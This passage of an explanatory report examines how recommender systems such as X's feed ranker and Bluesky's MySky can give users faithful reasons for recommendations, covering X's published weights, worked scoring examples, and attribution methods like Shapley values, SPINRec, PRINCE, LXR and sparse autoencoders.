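Publishing the code also does not prove that X runs it. Users have to trust that it does until outside reviewers confirm that the working system matches the public code. Musk promised in July to invite such reviewers, according to TechNews' *馬斯克：X 全面開源，貼文推薦演算法完全公開* (2026).

### Why one report does not cancel 468 likes

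X's ranking formula uses the probability that a particular viewer will like or report a post, not the number of likes or reports the post has received. After the August release, many people divided 234 by 0.5 and wrongly concluded that one report cancels 468 likes. JOPR points out this error and notes that a comment in X's code now explains it.

The division does give the correct ratio at which one probability offsets another. A 0.01% probability of a report takes 0.0234 off the score, as much as a 4.68% probability of a like adds. Reports need a large weight because they are rare. With a weight of −0.5, the same report probability would take off only 0.00005, so the risk of a report would barely affect the score.

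Trade coverage has helped to spread this mistake. Social Media Today repeated a summary that gave the weights in "points per action", as if each reply added five points to a post's total. An actual report doesn't subtract 234 points from a post, though it may still hurt the post in other ways, by influencing moderation or the data used to train the model.

This formula doesn't include the number of likes a post has, so a reason such as "This post ranks highly because it has 3,000 likes" would repeat the same misunderstanding, even if it sounds plausible. A large number of likes could affect the score indirectly by raising the model's estimate of how likely Ana is to like the post, but someone would have to examine the model to find out whether it did.

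### A worked example

Suppose X shows Ana a post with a recipe for fresh pasta. The example uses the August weights and invented probabilities, and it covers only four actions to keep the arithmetic short. The "average candidate" stands for the other posts X was considering for Ana at that moment.

| Action | Weight | Pasta post: probability | Pasta post: term | Average: probability | Average: term | Difference |
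|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 0.12 | 0.0600 | 0.11 | 0.0550 | 0.005 |
| Reply | 5 | 0.02 | 0.1000 | 0.018 | 0.0900 | 0.010 |
| Copy link | 20 | 0.004 | 0.0800 | 0.001 | 0.0200 | 0.060 |
| Report | −234 | 0.0001 | −0.0234 | 0.0001 | −0.0234 | 0 |
| Total | | | 0.2166 | | 0.1416 | 0.075 |

Copying the link accounts for 0.06 of the pasta post's 0.075 lead over the average candidate, or 80%. Using the newer weight of 0.708 for likes would barely change this, raising the lead to about 0.077. The reply term is the largest in the post's score, at 0.10, but the average candidate gets almost as much from replies, so they hardly help this post stand out. A simple program that picked the largest term would still tell Ana that she was seeing the post because she might reply to it.

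A reason must therefore specify, or at least imply, what the post is compared with. Other comparisons can lead to different answers. Suppose the post just below the pasta post has a total of 0.1606. It has the same like and report probabilities, but a lower reply probability (0.008) and a slightly higher link probability (0.0042). Suppose also the pasta post would score 0.1716 for an average user of X, who is less likely than Ana to like it (0.05) or reply to it (0.018) but equally likely to copy the link. The table shows how much each action contributes to the pasta post's lead in each comparison.

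| Pasta post in Ana's feed compared with | Like | Reply | Copy link | Total lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The average candidate for Ana | 0.005 | 0.010 | 0.060 | 0.075 |
| The post just below it | 0 | 0.060 | −0.004 | 0.056 |
| The same post shown to an average user | 0.035 | 0.010 | 0 | 0.045 |

The main reason is the link in the first row, replies in the second and likes in the third. All three are correct answers to different questions. Comparing the post with the average candidate is a sensible way to answer "Why did this post make it into my feed?" Comparing it with the post just below is better for "Why is this one first?" The comparison with the average user matters when Ana asks what the recommendation has to do with her. In this example, the post has a high link probability for everyone, perhaps because recipes are easy to pass on. It would therefore be false to tell Ana that the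 post suited her personal habit of sharing recipes, even though the link term put it ahead of the other candidates.

An app could use the first comparison by default, then use the third to check any reason that mentions the user's tastes. If the deciding term is about as high for everyone, the app should instead say that the post is widely shared.

The wording also has to match the size of the probabilities. A link probability of 0.004 means that Ana is predicted to copy the link once in 250 such posts. "We think you'll share this" would therefore be untrue, even though the sharing prediction decided the ranking. An accurate reason would be "You are more likely to share this than most posts we could have shown you", since 0.004 is four times the average candidate's 0.001.

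### What happens after the sum

The weighted sum is not the final score. JOPR found five adjustments that X applied to it in August, in this order.

| Adjustment | Effect |
|---|---|
| Floor for bad posts | Squeezes posts with negative totals into a narrow band just above zero, below all others |
| Exploration | Can lift one little-seen post by a small account to about position 15 or 16 |
| Author diversity | Multiplies an author's second post by 0.625, the third by 0.4375, the fourth by about 0.34, and so on down to 0.25 |
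| Discount for unfollowed accounts | Multiplies their posts by 0.75, along with replies and reposts from followed accounts |
| Variety | Chooses a mix of posts that score well without being too similar |

These can matter more than any of the predictions. If Ana doesn't follow the cook who posted the pasta recipe, its score falls from 0.2166 to about 0.162, and an original post with a sum of 0.17 from a baker she follows ranks above it. The most accurate reason for the baker's post is that Ana follows the baker. If she didn't, the discount would cut the post's score to about 0.128 and the pasta recipe would rank above it. If the recipe is also the cook's second post in the feed, its score drops to about 0.10.

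A post lifted by exploration needs a different kind of reason. In August, exploration covered authors with fewer than 1,000 followers and posts with fewer than 1,000 views. By the end of the year, according to Mick, it covered accounts with up to 50,000 followers but reached only people who read the post's language. Ana's app should label such a post with something like "A new post we're trying out". Showing her the largest term in the post's weighted sum would give the wrong reason, even if every number in the explanation were correct.

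The list changes further after ranking. The system selects 50 posts to show 35, which leaves spares in case a visibility check removes some. This check is stricter for authors the user doesn't follow. The advertising module may then move ordinary posts so that each advertisement appears next to suitable ones, and this can be the only reason a post is fifth.

A designer can find the deciding step by recording the whole calculation and repeating it with one part changed. If the post would have fallen out of the feed without the exploration lift, the reason is exploration. If it would have fallen out under the discount for unfollowed accounts, the reason is that Ana follows the author. If no adjustment made the difference, the app can compare the terms of the sum. If two causes are each enough to keep the post in the feed, removing only one changes nothing, so the app has to remove both at once.

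The record must be made when the posts are ranked. X changed the weight on "Not interested" at least four times between August and early December, so a reason calculated a month later might use different weights from the ones that ranked the post. X also keeps scored candidates for three minutes and can reuse them when someone refreshes the feed. Ana could mark a pasta post "Not interested", refresh at once and find similar posts ranked as before. A reason based on her latest activity would then include a tap that had not yet affected the scores.

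### What "we predict you will reply" leaves out

If the reply term did decide the ranking, the app could say, "You are more likely than usual to reply to this post." This would describe the calculation accurately, but Ana would learn what X wants from her and very little about what she likes. She could reasonably ask why a likely reply should count in a post's favour, and the answer is that somebody at X gave replies a weight of 5.

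A reply can also be angry. Ana might rarely reply to pasta posts she enjoys but always reply to people who put cream in carbonara. A model trained on her replies would correctly predict that she will reply to the next post about carbonara with cream, and the formula would raise that post's score even though it irritates her. Stanford University (2026) reports on research about this gap between engagement and what people care about.

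404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* quotes Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, who confirmed that the algorithm once favoured replies but said it no longer does. He said angry replies had trained the predictor to favour ragebait (posts designed to provoke anger), and that X responded by boosting posts from friends.

In the August code, that boost adds 15 points of reply weight to original posts by people the user follows who also follow the user. If the pasta post came from such a person, its reply term would rise from 0.10 to 0.40 and its total from 0.2166 to 0.5166. Friends are probably less likely to enrage one another, so the change makes a high reply term a better sign of a post Ana would welcome. But the size of the boost depends on how likely she is to reply, so it adds almost nothing to the scores of photographs from a mutual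 follower that she always enjoys without replying.

X also labels posts that seem to solicit replies. According to its description of the label, predicted replies do not count when it ranks these posts. Mick found that the system now looks up the labels while building a feed, but the final switch is not in the public code, so he could only guess that the rule is active. If the rule is active, an explanation has to account for it. A carbonara post might have a high reply probability that adds nothing to its score, and the app would then be wrong to cite replies as the reason for showing it.

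Copying a link is similarly ambiguous, because people send recipes both to friends who would love them and to friends who would laugh at them. Rewording the reason cannot fix this, because the formula does not distinguish between the two. An honest app could say "You are more likely than usual to share this" and let Ana decide whether that is a good reason to show it to her. It should not present the prediction as "because you love pasta".

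### What published code cannot tell Ana

Even with the weights public, Ana would need three other things to work out her own reasons. The first is the trained model, because the code that defines a neural network does not contain what the network has learned. The second is the data X fed into it about her, including her history and the embedding X had learned for her. The third is the set of other candidates, because a score of 0.2166 could rank first on a quiet morning and fortieth during the World Cup.

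Researchers made similar complaints about the January release. Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026) reports their view that it lacked the kind of transparency that would help anyone understand how X works. The later releases partly address this. Keith Coleman, X's vice president of product, said in August that outsiders could run some systems themselves, including the ranker. A researcher can now feed in an invented user and study how the ranking responds. This can reveal general tendencies, but it can explain what Ana saw on Tuesday only if the researcher has her data and the same version of the model.

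X released an "Under the Hood" settings page along with the August code. People who have posted at least ten times in the past month can use it to download a file listing any labels that X applied to their account or posts during the past calendar month, including labels that might limit their visibility. *X shares new insights into transparency and shadowbanning* (Hutchinson, 2026) quotes a statement in which X said it wanted people to be able to answer for themselves whether a platform was limiting their reach, whether the system was fair, and "why they see particular content".

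The tool helps mainly with the first of these. The cook who posted the pasta recipe can find out whether X has labelled the account as spam, which is useful to someone who suspects X of secretly hiding their posts. But the file reports totals for the month, so it can't show how many places a label moved one post down in one reader's feed. It also doesn't explain Ana's own feed, and if she never posts on X, she can't download the file at all.

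X could close much of this gap without publishing more code. When it ranks a post for Ana, its servers already have her data, the model, the weights and the other candidates. X could store the few terms that decided the result and show them to her when she asks. A small independent feed already does something similar.

### Weights that users can see and set

MySky is a feed for Bluesky, a social network where anyone can publish a ranking system for others to use. Jonathan Stray of the University of California, Berkeley, and Renée DiResta of Georgetown University built it, originally as GreenEarth. Stray (2026) reported in *GreenEarth is now MySky* that it had more than 60,000 daily users by late August 2026.

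*Meet the algorithm you can actually control and understand* (DiResta and Kramer, 2026) shows a panel whose settings follow the stages of a recommender. In it, 30% of the posts come from accounts the user follows, 20% from posts those accounts liked, 25% from authors and topics the user has liked, and 25% from popular posts elsewhere. Raising one share lowers the others. Another slider sets how far back the feed looks, from a few hours to a week. These settings give users control over retrieval as well as ranking.

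The ranking stage gives each post one score for how likely the user is to like, share or comment on it, and another for how constructive it is. By default, each score has a weight of 0.5. AT Protocol's *MySky* describes a constructive post as one that might contain reasoned argument, personal experience, curiosity or an honest attempt to communicate across differences. The post need not be polite, and *Now You Can Choose a Constructive Feed* (Tech and Social Cohesion, 2026) explains that angry posts can qualify if the conflict helps people relate to one another. Users can also adjust a slider for politics, and the panel lists penalties for repeated authors and topics.

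Because the user can see the weights, a reason can include them. Suppose the app scores posts from 0 to 1 for engagement and constructiveness. A furious post about carbonara scores 0.8 for engagement and 0.2 for constructiveness, while a patient explanation of why the sauce curdles scores 0.4 and 0.7. With both weights at 0.5, the explanation ranks first, with a total of 0.55 against 0.50. If Ana lowers only the constructiveness weight, to w, the furious post's total becomes 0.4 + 0.2w and the explanation's becomes 0.2 + 0.7w. These are equal when w is 0.4, so the app could show her this accurate reason: "This post is above the other because your Constructive setting is 0.5. Below 0.4, they would swap places." Ana can test this counterfactual reason by moving the slider.

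MySky has a panel called "Why Am I Seeing This?", which gives a post's source and the part that ranking and diversity played in its position. This is enough information to write such a reason, though MySky does not phrase its reasons this way. Instagram's "From Running" label names an interest but not how much it counted. X publishes how much each action counts, but does not show how those figures apply to a particular post in a user's feed. MySky gives users both the settings and their effect on a particular post.

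There is little evidence so far about how people use the sliders and explanations. The feed attracts 60,000 daily users, but that doesn't mean many of them open the panel. In an earlier project, the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, Stray and his colleagues found that feeds favouring posts that bridge divides measurably reduced hostility between political groups. That supports ranking by constructiveness, but it doesn't show that sliders or explanations help. Most people probably keep the defaults, which the developers chose. DiResta and Stray acknowledge that "there is no value-free algorithm", and they don't claim to have found the right values.

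Sliders also require people to translate a wish into numbers. Someone who wants more local news and fewer arguments may not know which slider to move. Princeton Engineering's *What happens when social media users take back control?* (2026) covers Bonsai, a system that lets people describe the feed they want in words. It turns the description into choices about where to look, what to filter out and how to rank the rest, and people can inspect and change those choices. Its developers tested it with 15 Bluesky users over several weeks. Participants discovered new material and kept out irrelevant or toxic posts, but building a feed took more effort than they were used to. They also wanted to see more of how the system worked before they would trust it.

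The fifteen participants agreed to spend weeks adjusting a feed, so they were probably more patient than most users, and even they noticed the effort. A designer should therefore expect most people to want a good default, a reason beside each post, and a quick way to get from that reason to the one setting that would change the result. MySky's developers also plan to let people describe their ideal feed in words, with a language model scoring each post against the description. This would be easier to use than sliders but harder to explain, because a weight of 0.5 has an exact effect on the sum, while the effect of a phrase such as "fewer arguments" depends on how the model interprets it.

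Even a slider changes only how much a score counts after the system has computed it. MySky predicts engagement with a neural network, much as the larger platforms do. Its panel can show Ana that predicted engagement moved the carbonara post up, and she can reduce the weight on engagement for every post in her feed. But to object to this one prediction, she would need to know what in her history led the network to make it.

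## Tracing a neural prediction to causes the user recognises

The app put a clip about a cooking school in Sicily in Ana's feed because a neural network estimated a 0.60 probability that she would watch it to the end. To give her a reason like "because you watched these three videos", the app has to trace that estimate back to events in her history. This is called attribution, which means dividing a model's output among the inputs that produced it.

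The simplest experiment is to change the history and run the network again. Suppose Ana has watched only cooking and travel videos, and the network gives the clip these scores:

| History given to the network | Score |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.10 |
| Cooking videos only | 0.30 |
| Travel videos only | 0.20 |
| Both | 0.60 |

Cooking alone adds 0.20 to the score, and travel alone adds 0.10. Together they add 0.50, so the remaining 0.20 comes from the combination, which makes sense for a clip about both. An attribution method needs a rule for assigning that 0.20.

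### Shapley values

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its members. They average each input's effect over every order in which the inputs could be added. Adding cooking first raises the score from 0.10 to 0.30, a gain of 0.20. Adding it after travel raises the score from 0.20 to 0.60, a gain of 0.40. Cooking gets the average of these gains, 0.30. Travel adds 0.10 if it comes first and 0.30 if it comes second, so it gets 0.20. The two shares add up to 0.50, the difference between Ana's score and the score for an empty history.

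For a history of n videos, the share of video i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of the other videos, and v(S) is the score when the history contains only S. The first bracket is the fraction of all orderings in which exactly the videos in S come before video i.

The formula requires a score for every possible subset of the history. Twenty videos have about a million subsets, and fifty have more than a quadrillion, so working systems have to approximate. *From Top-1 to Top-K* (Nguyen, Pham and colleagues, 2026) reports that one approximation took 0.7 seconds per explanation on film data and 1.3 seconds on music data. That is acceptable when someone taps "Why this?", but too slow to prepare a reason for every item in every feed.

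The approximation can also be poor. Barkan, Schein and colleagues (2026), in *Fidelity-Aware Recommendation Explanations via Stochastic Path Integration*, tested a version called SHAP4Rec, which saves time by clustering the data. In all six combinations of dataset and recommender they report, it identified influential items less well than a crude rule that picks the items in the user's history most similar to the recommended one. Another approximation, DeepSHAP, beat the crude rule in all six. A vendor's statement that its reasons "use Shapley values" is therefore weak evidence of their quality.

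Even exact Shapley values can mislead when a history contains near-duplicates. Suppose Ana has watched five almost identical pasta clips, any one of which is enough to raise a score by 0.30, and one travel video that raises it by 0.10. The pasta clips split the 0.30 equally, so each gets 0.06 and the travel video ranks first, although the pasta clips together add three times as much to the score. The app can avoid this by grouping the videos by interest and computing a share for each group. Meta's CLEAR already links events to interests, which would supply the groups. Eight groups have only 256 subsets, so the app could compute their shares exactly.

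### Path integration and SPINRec

Path integration doesn't remove videos outright. It starts from some other history, called the baseline, turns it gradually into Ana's, and adds up how sensitive the score is to each video along the way. If x is Ana's history and z is the baseline, each written as a list with 1 for a watched video and 0 for an unwatched one, then

share of video i = (xᵢ − zᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ at the point z + s(x − z) ds

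Here f is the network's score, and s runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at Ana's history. Software approximates the integral by summing over small steps. The shares add up to f(x) − f(z).

Suppose the network in the example follows f = 0.10 + 0.20c + 0.10t + 0.20ct between the four known scores, where c is the amount of cooking and t the amount of travel. Starting from an empty history, both rise together from 0 to 1. The sensitivity to cooking is 0.20 + 0.20t, which averages 0.30 along the path, and the sensitivity to travel averages 0.20. These averages match the Shapley values.

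The result changes with the baseline. If the path starts from a user who watches only travel videos, cooking gets 0.40 and travel gets nothing, because both histories contain travel. These values correctly explain why Ana's score is higher than that user's, rather than why it is higher than the original baseline's.

Barkan and colleagues' method, SPINRec, is the first to adapt path integration to recommenders. They argue that an empty history makes a poor baseline. A video Ana has never watched stays at 0 along the whole path and gets no share, yet a recommender can learn a good deal from what people haven't watched. SPINRec instead uses the histories of randomly chosen real users as baselines and computes a set of shares from each. It keeps the set that does best on a deletion test of the kind described below. When they varied the number of baselines, improvements levelled off at about ten.

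Each explanation takes about ten paths and then many more runs of the recommender to compare the results. The computation grows in proportion to the number of items and baselines, which is far better than doubling with every video. But the network has to score histories in which someone has watched 0.4 of a video, and its training data may not have included any such history. The random baselines also make reasons harder to write, because SPINRec may explain one clip by comparing Ana with a football fan and the next by comparing her with a gardener, and the sentence she reads won't mention either.

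### Searching for what would remove the clip

Ana may care less about shares than about what she could have done differently, which a counterfactual reason would tell her.

Suppose the app shows only clips that score at least 0.35. Without her cooking videos the Sicilian clip scores 0.20, and without her travel videos it scores 0.30. Removing either set of videos takes the clip out of the feed, so both were necessary. But the Shapley values give cooking 50% more credit than travel. Both results are correct, because Shapley values divide up the size of the score, while the counterfactual test depends only on whether the score reaches 0.35.

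The counterfactual answer therefore depends on where the line is.

| Display cut-off | What would remove the clip | Shapley values |
|---|---|---|
| 0.35 | Removing cooking, or removing travel | Cooking 0.30, travel 0.20 |
| 0.25 | Removing cooking | Cooking 0.30, travel 0.20 |
| 0.15 | Only removing both | Cooking 0.30, travel 0.20 |

In a real feed, competing clips set the cut-off, so it changes from hour to hour. A counterfactual reason that was true in the morning can be false by the evening, even if Ana has watched nothing in between. With the cut-off at 0.35, a program that looks for the smallest sufficient change will find two that are equally small. If it reports only the first, Ana may conclude that travel had nothing to do with the recommendation.

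*PRINCE* (Ghazimatin, Balalau and colleagues, 2019) presents an early system of this kind. Its recommender is a network of users, items, reviews and categories. An imaginary walker starts at the user, follows links at random and keeps returning to the start, and the system recommends the new item the walker visits most. Each of the user's actions, such as rating a product, is a link leading out from the user.

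PRINCE takes a possible replacement for the recommended item and calculates how much each of the user's actions favours the recommended item over the replacement. It deletes the most favourable action, then the next, until the replacement ranks higher than the recommended item. In a small worked example, one action favours the recommended item by 0.095 and another favours the replacement by 0.022. Deleting the first is enough. PRINCE repeats this for other replacements and keeps the shortest list of deletions. The researchers prove that no shorter list would work for any of the replacements considered.

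In one example from Amazon data, the system recommended a baby stroller, but would have recommended a Google Chromecast if the user hadn't rated a nursery storage unit highly. When the replacement had to come from the original top five, explanations listed an average of 3.4 actions on Amazon data and 1.7 on data from Goodreads, a book review site. Allowing replacements from the top 20 reduced these averages to 1.8 and 1.1, because a longer list is more likely to contain an item that was nearly recommended. An explanation took under a millisecond if the system had computed the walker's scores in advance, and about a minute on the Amazon data otherwise. PRINCE names only the user's own actions, so its explanations never reveal what other people bought.

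The proof works because each action makes a fixed contribution to the comparison. In a neural network, the effect of one video can depend on all the others. A successor called ACCENT, presented in *Counterfactual Explanations for Neural Recommenders* (2021), replaces the exact contributions with influence values. These estimate how a prediction would change without a particular interaction, which avoids retraining the model for every candidate. As *Mitigating Popularity Bias in Counterfactual Explanations using Large Language Models* (2025) sets out, ACCENT looks for the smallest set E of past interactions for which

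score of the recommended item without E < score of the replacement without E

Estimates can be wrong. *On the Relationship Between Counterfactual Explainer and Recommender* (2022) warns that searching greedily, one deletion at a time, can produce shorter explanations with more errors.

Searching separately for every user also takes a lot of computation. A newer method, LXR, trains a second network to predict the result of the search. This network takes a user's history and a recommended item and gives each past item an importance score between 0 and 1. Training favours scores for which deleting the important items pushes the recommendation down. The recommender stays fixed during training.

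Nguyen and colleagues retested eleven methods under the same conditions. The table shows their results for three of these methods, using matrix factorisation. A method succeeds when deleting the items it identifies pushes the recommended item out of the top five.

| Method | Success, films | Films named | Success, music | Music items named | Seconds per explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRINCE | 11% | 9.0 | 19% | 4.5 | 0.3–0.4 |
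| ACCENT | 15% | 1.0 | 23% | 0.9 | 0.2–0.3 |
| LXR | 76% | 10.8 | 65% | 2.5 | 0.002, after training |

The comparison puts the two older methods at a disadvantage because they were designed to replace the top item with another, which is easier than removing it from the top five. PRINCE was also never meant for matrix factorisation. LXR's result on films is less useful than it looks, since few people want to read a reason that lists eleven films. On music, its two or three items would fit in a sentence, but that sentence would be false about a third of the time.

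The best method also varied with the recommender. LXR was strong on two types, but a simpler method, LIME-RS, beat it by a wide margin on a third. LIME-RS fits a linear formula to the recommender's behaviour around one person's history. For recommenders that work on the whole network of users and items, one method succeeded 93% of the time on films. But it changed an average of about 221,000 links to do so, in a dataset with about 575,000, which is far too many to give a user as a reason.

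*Why This, Not That?* (Varasteh, Bogina and colleagues, 2026) adapts LXR to explain why one item ranks above another. The simplest version scores each past video by multiplying its importance for the higher item by one minus its importance for the lower item. Suppose a video about tomato sauce has an importance of 0.9 for the Sicilian clip and 0.1 for the clip below it, while a kitchen tour has 0.8 for both. The sauce video scores 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 and the tour scores 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. The tour was equally important for both clips, so it does little to explain their order.

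### Why attention weights are an unsafe shortcut

Many recommenders are transformers, which compute attention weights as they run. Each weight sets how much information the network takes from one video in Ana's history at a particular step. The weights need no extra computation, and they look like percentages because they add up to 1. The video with the largest weight is therefore an easy explanation to show Ana, but it may not be what caused the recommendation.

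A video's effect on the score depends on its weight multiplied by the amount it would add at full weight. Suppose a single step gives a pasta video a weight of 0.7, a travel video 0.2 and a fish market video 0.1. If they would add 0.1, 0.5 and 3.0 to the score at full weight, they actually add 0.07, 0.10 and 0.30, so the fish market video has the largest effect even though it has the smallest weight.

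Real transformers repeat this step in many layers. After the first layer, the position that held the pasta video holds a mixture of several videos, so a large weight on that position may be passing on information about travel. Weights are never negative, so they can't show whether a video raised or lowered the score. Because the weights must add up to 1, some video will get a large weight even if the history hardly matters. A builder can use attention to shortlist videos to check, but should then delete each one and see whether the score changes.

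### Finding readable features inside the network

Attributing a prediction to single videos can produce a long list of videos that each contribute a small share. *Monosemanticity in Recommender Systems* (2026) argues that such methods help explain individual predictions but usually don't show what the embeddings mean. An alternative is to find parts of the network's internal representation that correspond to something a person would recognise.

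One way to trace a prediction to causes the user recognises is to build the recommender with a concept bottleneck. The network must express the user's history as scores for named concepts, such as 0.8 for "Italian cooking", and compute its recommendations from those scores alone, which makes the reasons easy to read off. This requires a new recommender, limited to the concepts its designers thought of. If they let other numbers bypass the concepts to regain accuracy, the reasons become incomplete. LACE shows how easily that happens, because its readable labels stand for averages that people cannot interpret.

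A sparse autoencoder can be added to a recommender that already exists. It is a small network that rewrites each embedding as a combination of a few features from a long list:

a = ReLU(W₁(x − b)), and x ≈ W₂a + b

Here x is the embedding, a holds the strength of each feature, and ReLU turns negative numbers into 0. W₁, W₂ and b are numbers learned by training the autoencoder to reproduce x accurately. To keep most features at 0, designers either penalise the total strength or, as in *Opening the Black Box* (2025), keep only the strongest few. Each feature corresponds to a direction in the space of embeddings, and if the whole space rotates, that direction rotates with it. This avoids part of the problem from the start of Ana's story, where rotating the embeddings changed the meaning of every number.

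In *User Embeddings are Superpositions of Interpretable Behavioral Modes*, Kozaczuk, Dong and colleagues (2026) tested the idea at Amazon. They invented 100,000 shoppers, gave each a mixture of two to six of 75 known types, such as "dog lover" or "new parent", and had a language model write matching purchase histories. They then trained a transformer recommender on the histories and an autoencoder on its user embeddings. The autoencoder found directions for 73 of the 75 types. It was less accurate at estimating each shopper's mixture, scoring 0.58 on a measure where 1 is perfect and the best possible linear method would have scored 0.78. An app's developers could therefore be fairly confident that its embeddings contain a "dog lover" direction, but less confident about how much of a dog lover Ana is.

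The features come without names, so Kozaczuk and colleagues showed a language model the histories of users in whom a feature was strong and others in whom it was absent, and asked what the first group had in common. On real film data, this produced labels such as "1990s B-grade sci-fi action". The average viewer had about 80 active features out of 1,024, far too many to include in the reason for a recommendation. One interest can also be split across several features. On the invented shoppers, merging similar features roughly doubled the typical correlation with the true types, from 0.35 to 0.70.

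Some researchers doubt that sparse autoencoders find real structure. Kozaczuk and colleagues cite work on language models in which autoencoders with frozen, random directions did as well as trained ones. In their own tests on invented shoppers, a similar autoencoder kept up with the trained one only when the list of features was much longer than the embedding. They didn't repeat that comparison on real data, where nobody knows the shoppers' true types.

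For Ana, the bigger problem is that a feature can be strong in her embedding without contributing to the recommendation of the Sicilian clip. Kozaczuk and colleagues used their features to find audiences, such as gardeners, not to explain recommendations. To use a feature as a reason, the app has to subtract it from the embedding and score the clip again. If removing "Mediterranean travel" lowers the score from 0.60 to 0.35, the feature mattered, and the app can delete videos one by one to find which ones produced the feature.

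Builders should first check that the autoencoder has captured what the recommender uses. *Sparse Autoencoders for Sequential Recommendation Models* (2025) describes a good test, in which the researchers replaced one layer's output with the autoencoder's reconstruction and measured how the recommendations changed. If the recommendations get much worse, the features are missing something important. A trained autoencoder takes little compute to run, but retraining the recommender can change the directions that the features correspond to, and then someone has to retrain the autoencoder and name its features again.

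### Turning attributions into a sentence

By now the app might have a short list: cooking 0.30, travel 0.20. A template could turn this into "Because you watch cooking and travel videos". A language model could write a livelier reason, such as "You seem to be dreaming of a kitchen with a view of Mount Etna". Ana might enjoy that more, although the list gives no basis for mentioning dreams or Etna.

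For years, systems that wrote explanations learned to imitate customers' reviews instead of starting from such a list, because websites had millions of reviews and researchers needed training examples. But a review describes a customer's experience with a product or hotel, and the recommender made its choice before that experience. Sani, Meskin and colleagues (2025) show the results in *FIRE*. When one guest had praised a hotel's selection of hot and cold dishes, several of the older systems wrote about comfortable beds, and one wrote that the pool area was nice. Only 8% of the sentences that PETER, a well-known system, wrote about hotels were distinct.

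A language model learns which words are likely to follow others. "The pool is nice" is a likely sentence about a hotel, so a model can produce it, in perfect grammar, for a hotel without a pool, for a guest who can't swim, or for a recommendation that had nothing to do with swimming.

The usual scores don't catch such errors. Kabongo and Guigue (2025), in *On the Factual Consistency of Text-based Explainable Recommendation Models*, tested six systems on five categories of Amazon products. They broke each customer's review into single statements, such as that the material of a sweater feels cheap, and checked whether the statements in the generated explanation agreed with them. The systems scored between 0.81 and 0.90 out of 1 on BERTScore, a common measure of similarity in meaning, but the reviews supported only 4% to 33% of their statements, depending on the system and the category.

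These figures make the systems look somewhat worse than they are. The average review contained about five statements, so an explanation could correctly describe a sweater as warm and still fail because the customer hadn't mentioned warmth. The systems also had to predict what somebody would write later, and the strongest of them used Llama 2, which dates from 2023. Newer models would probably make fewer mistakes about products. But a review contains no information about the recommender's calculation, so even a perfect score would not show that the explanation was faithful.

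In FIRE, a language model reads past reviews and extracts what each user needs and what each hotel, film or restaurant offers. Software groups these phrases into readable categories, such as cleanliness or location. A model made of decision trees then predicts whether the user will feel positive, neutral or negative about an item. FIRE computes approximate Shapley values, which estimate how much each category contributed to the prediction. It gives a language model the predicted feeling and the names of the categories with the largest values. The language model must then write an explanation of 20 to 30 words that uses no more than five categories and connects a user's need with a feature of the item.

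The decision trees predicted ratings about as well as the competing neural systems. So FIRE's approach is attractive if a company can use decision trees, but it doesn't address the hardest part of Ana's problem, explaining a neural network that works on embeddings.

FIRE's sentences can still be flawed. It picks categories by the size of their Shapley values, regardless of whether they are positive or negative. Unless the text generator also receives the sign, it may praise a category that lowered the prediction. Sani and colleagues show other failures, including one in which FIRE cites a hotel's concierge and spacious bathrooms when recommending it to someone who wants convenient dining.

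They also tested FIRE by comparing its explanations with people's reviews. For hotels, it identified the right need in 56% of cases, compared with 30% to 46% for the other systems. For restaurants, it only tied with the best of the others. This is a strange test to choose, because FIRE's makers object to treating reviews as explanations. It also doesn't show whether the sentences match the decision trees' logic. They could have checked this by deleting the categories each sentence mentioned and running the prediction again.

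Readers are unlikely to notice the errors. *HELM* (2026) reports a gap between experts' ratings of explanations and the results of automatic fact-checking, and recommends requiring companies to verify explanations before showing them. *The Utility of LLMs in Recommender Systems Explanation Evaluation* (2026) notes that an explanation that isn't factual can still persuade people to accept a recommendation.

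The safest arrangement lets the language model word the explanation but not choose the causes. The app gives it the two or three videos that passed a test, says whether each raised or lowered the score, and asks for one sentence. Ordinary software then checks that the sentence mentions those videos and no others. A second language model can look for added claims, such as the dream of Mount Etna. If the sentence fails a check, the app uses the template instead. Explanations produced this way are less charming, but Ana can believe them.

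### Testing a reason by deletion

A builder can test whether a reason is faithful without asking any users. The builder records a recommendation's score and rank, deletes the inputs that the reason names, reruns the recommender and records the change. The builder then restores those inputs and repeats the test, deleting the same number of other inputs. If the reason is faithful, deleting the named inputs should lower the score and rank much more. When the inputs are videos, the others can be picked at random, but picking those most similar to the recommended item makes a harder and more informative test, since anyone could have guessed those.

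*Can Explanations Improve Recommendations?* (2025) applies this test to written explanations from RecPIE, a system that recommends places. Removing places that the explanation mentioned had 1.71 times the effect of removing others, the highest ratio among the systems compared. This is encouraging, though many individual explanations can still be wrong when the ratio is well above 1.

Barkan and colleagues ran the most extensive tests of attribution. In one, they deleted the three items that each method ranked as most important and checked whether the top recommendation was still in the top five. This is close to a direct test of the explanation "because you watched these three videos". The table gives the share of recommendations that stayed in the top five, so lower is better.

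| Data and recommender | SPINRec | Path integration from an empty history | Most similar items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Films, matrix factorisation | 94% | 95% | 96% |
| Films, variational autoencoder | 79% | 85% | 94% |
| Films, neural collaborative filtering | 75% | 80% | 84% |
| Music, matrix factorisation | 58% | 61% | 67% |
| Music, variational autoencoder | 60% | 65% | 74% |
| Music, neural collaborative filtering | 56% | 59% | 71% |

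The last two recommenders in each group are neural networks. SPINRec has the lowest figure in every row, but the differences are modest, and even deleting the items it chose usually did not remove the recommendation. When two items were deleted instead of three, 90% of the films recommended by the variational autoencoder stayed in the top five.

SPINRec may still have chosen well. In the version of the film data that Nguyen and colleagues used, the average person had 95 films in their history, and a recommendation based on forty of them will remain if any three are removed. But this does limit what an app can truthfully tell the user. "These three films counted most" could be true in all these cases, while "You would not have seen this without these three films" would usually be false. Before writing the explanation, the app can delete the three items and check whether the recommendation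 remains.

Another common measure makes SPINRec's advantage look large. It averages the results as the history is deleted step by step, starting with the most important items. Lower scores are again better, and SPINRec scores 0.19 for the variational autoencoder on films, against 0.41 for the most similar items and 0.60 for SHAP4Rec. But when Nguyen and colleagues used this kind of measure, they deleted a tenth of the history at each step, or nine or ten films for the average person. Most of the score therefore depends on deleting many more films than would fit in a reason that a user would read.

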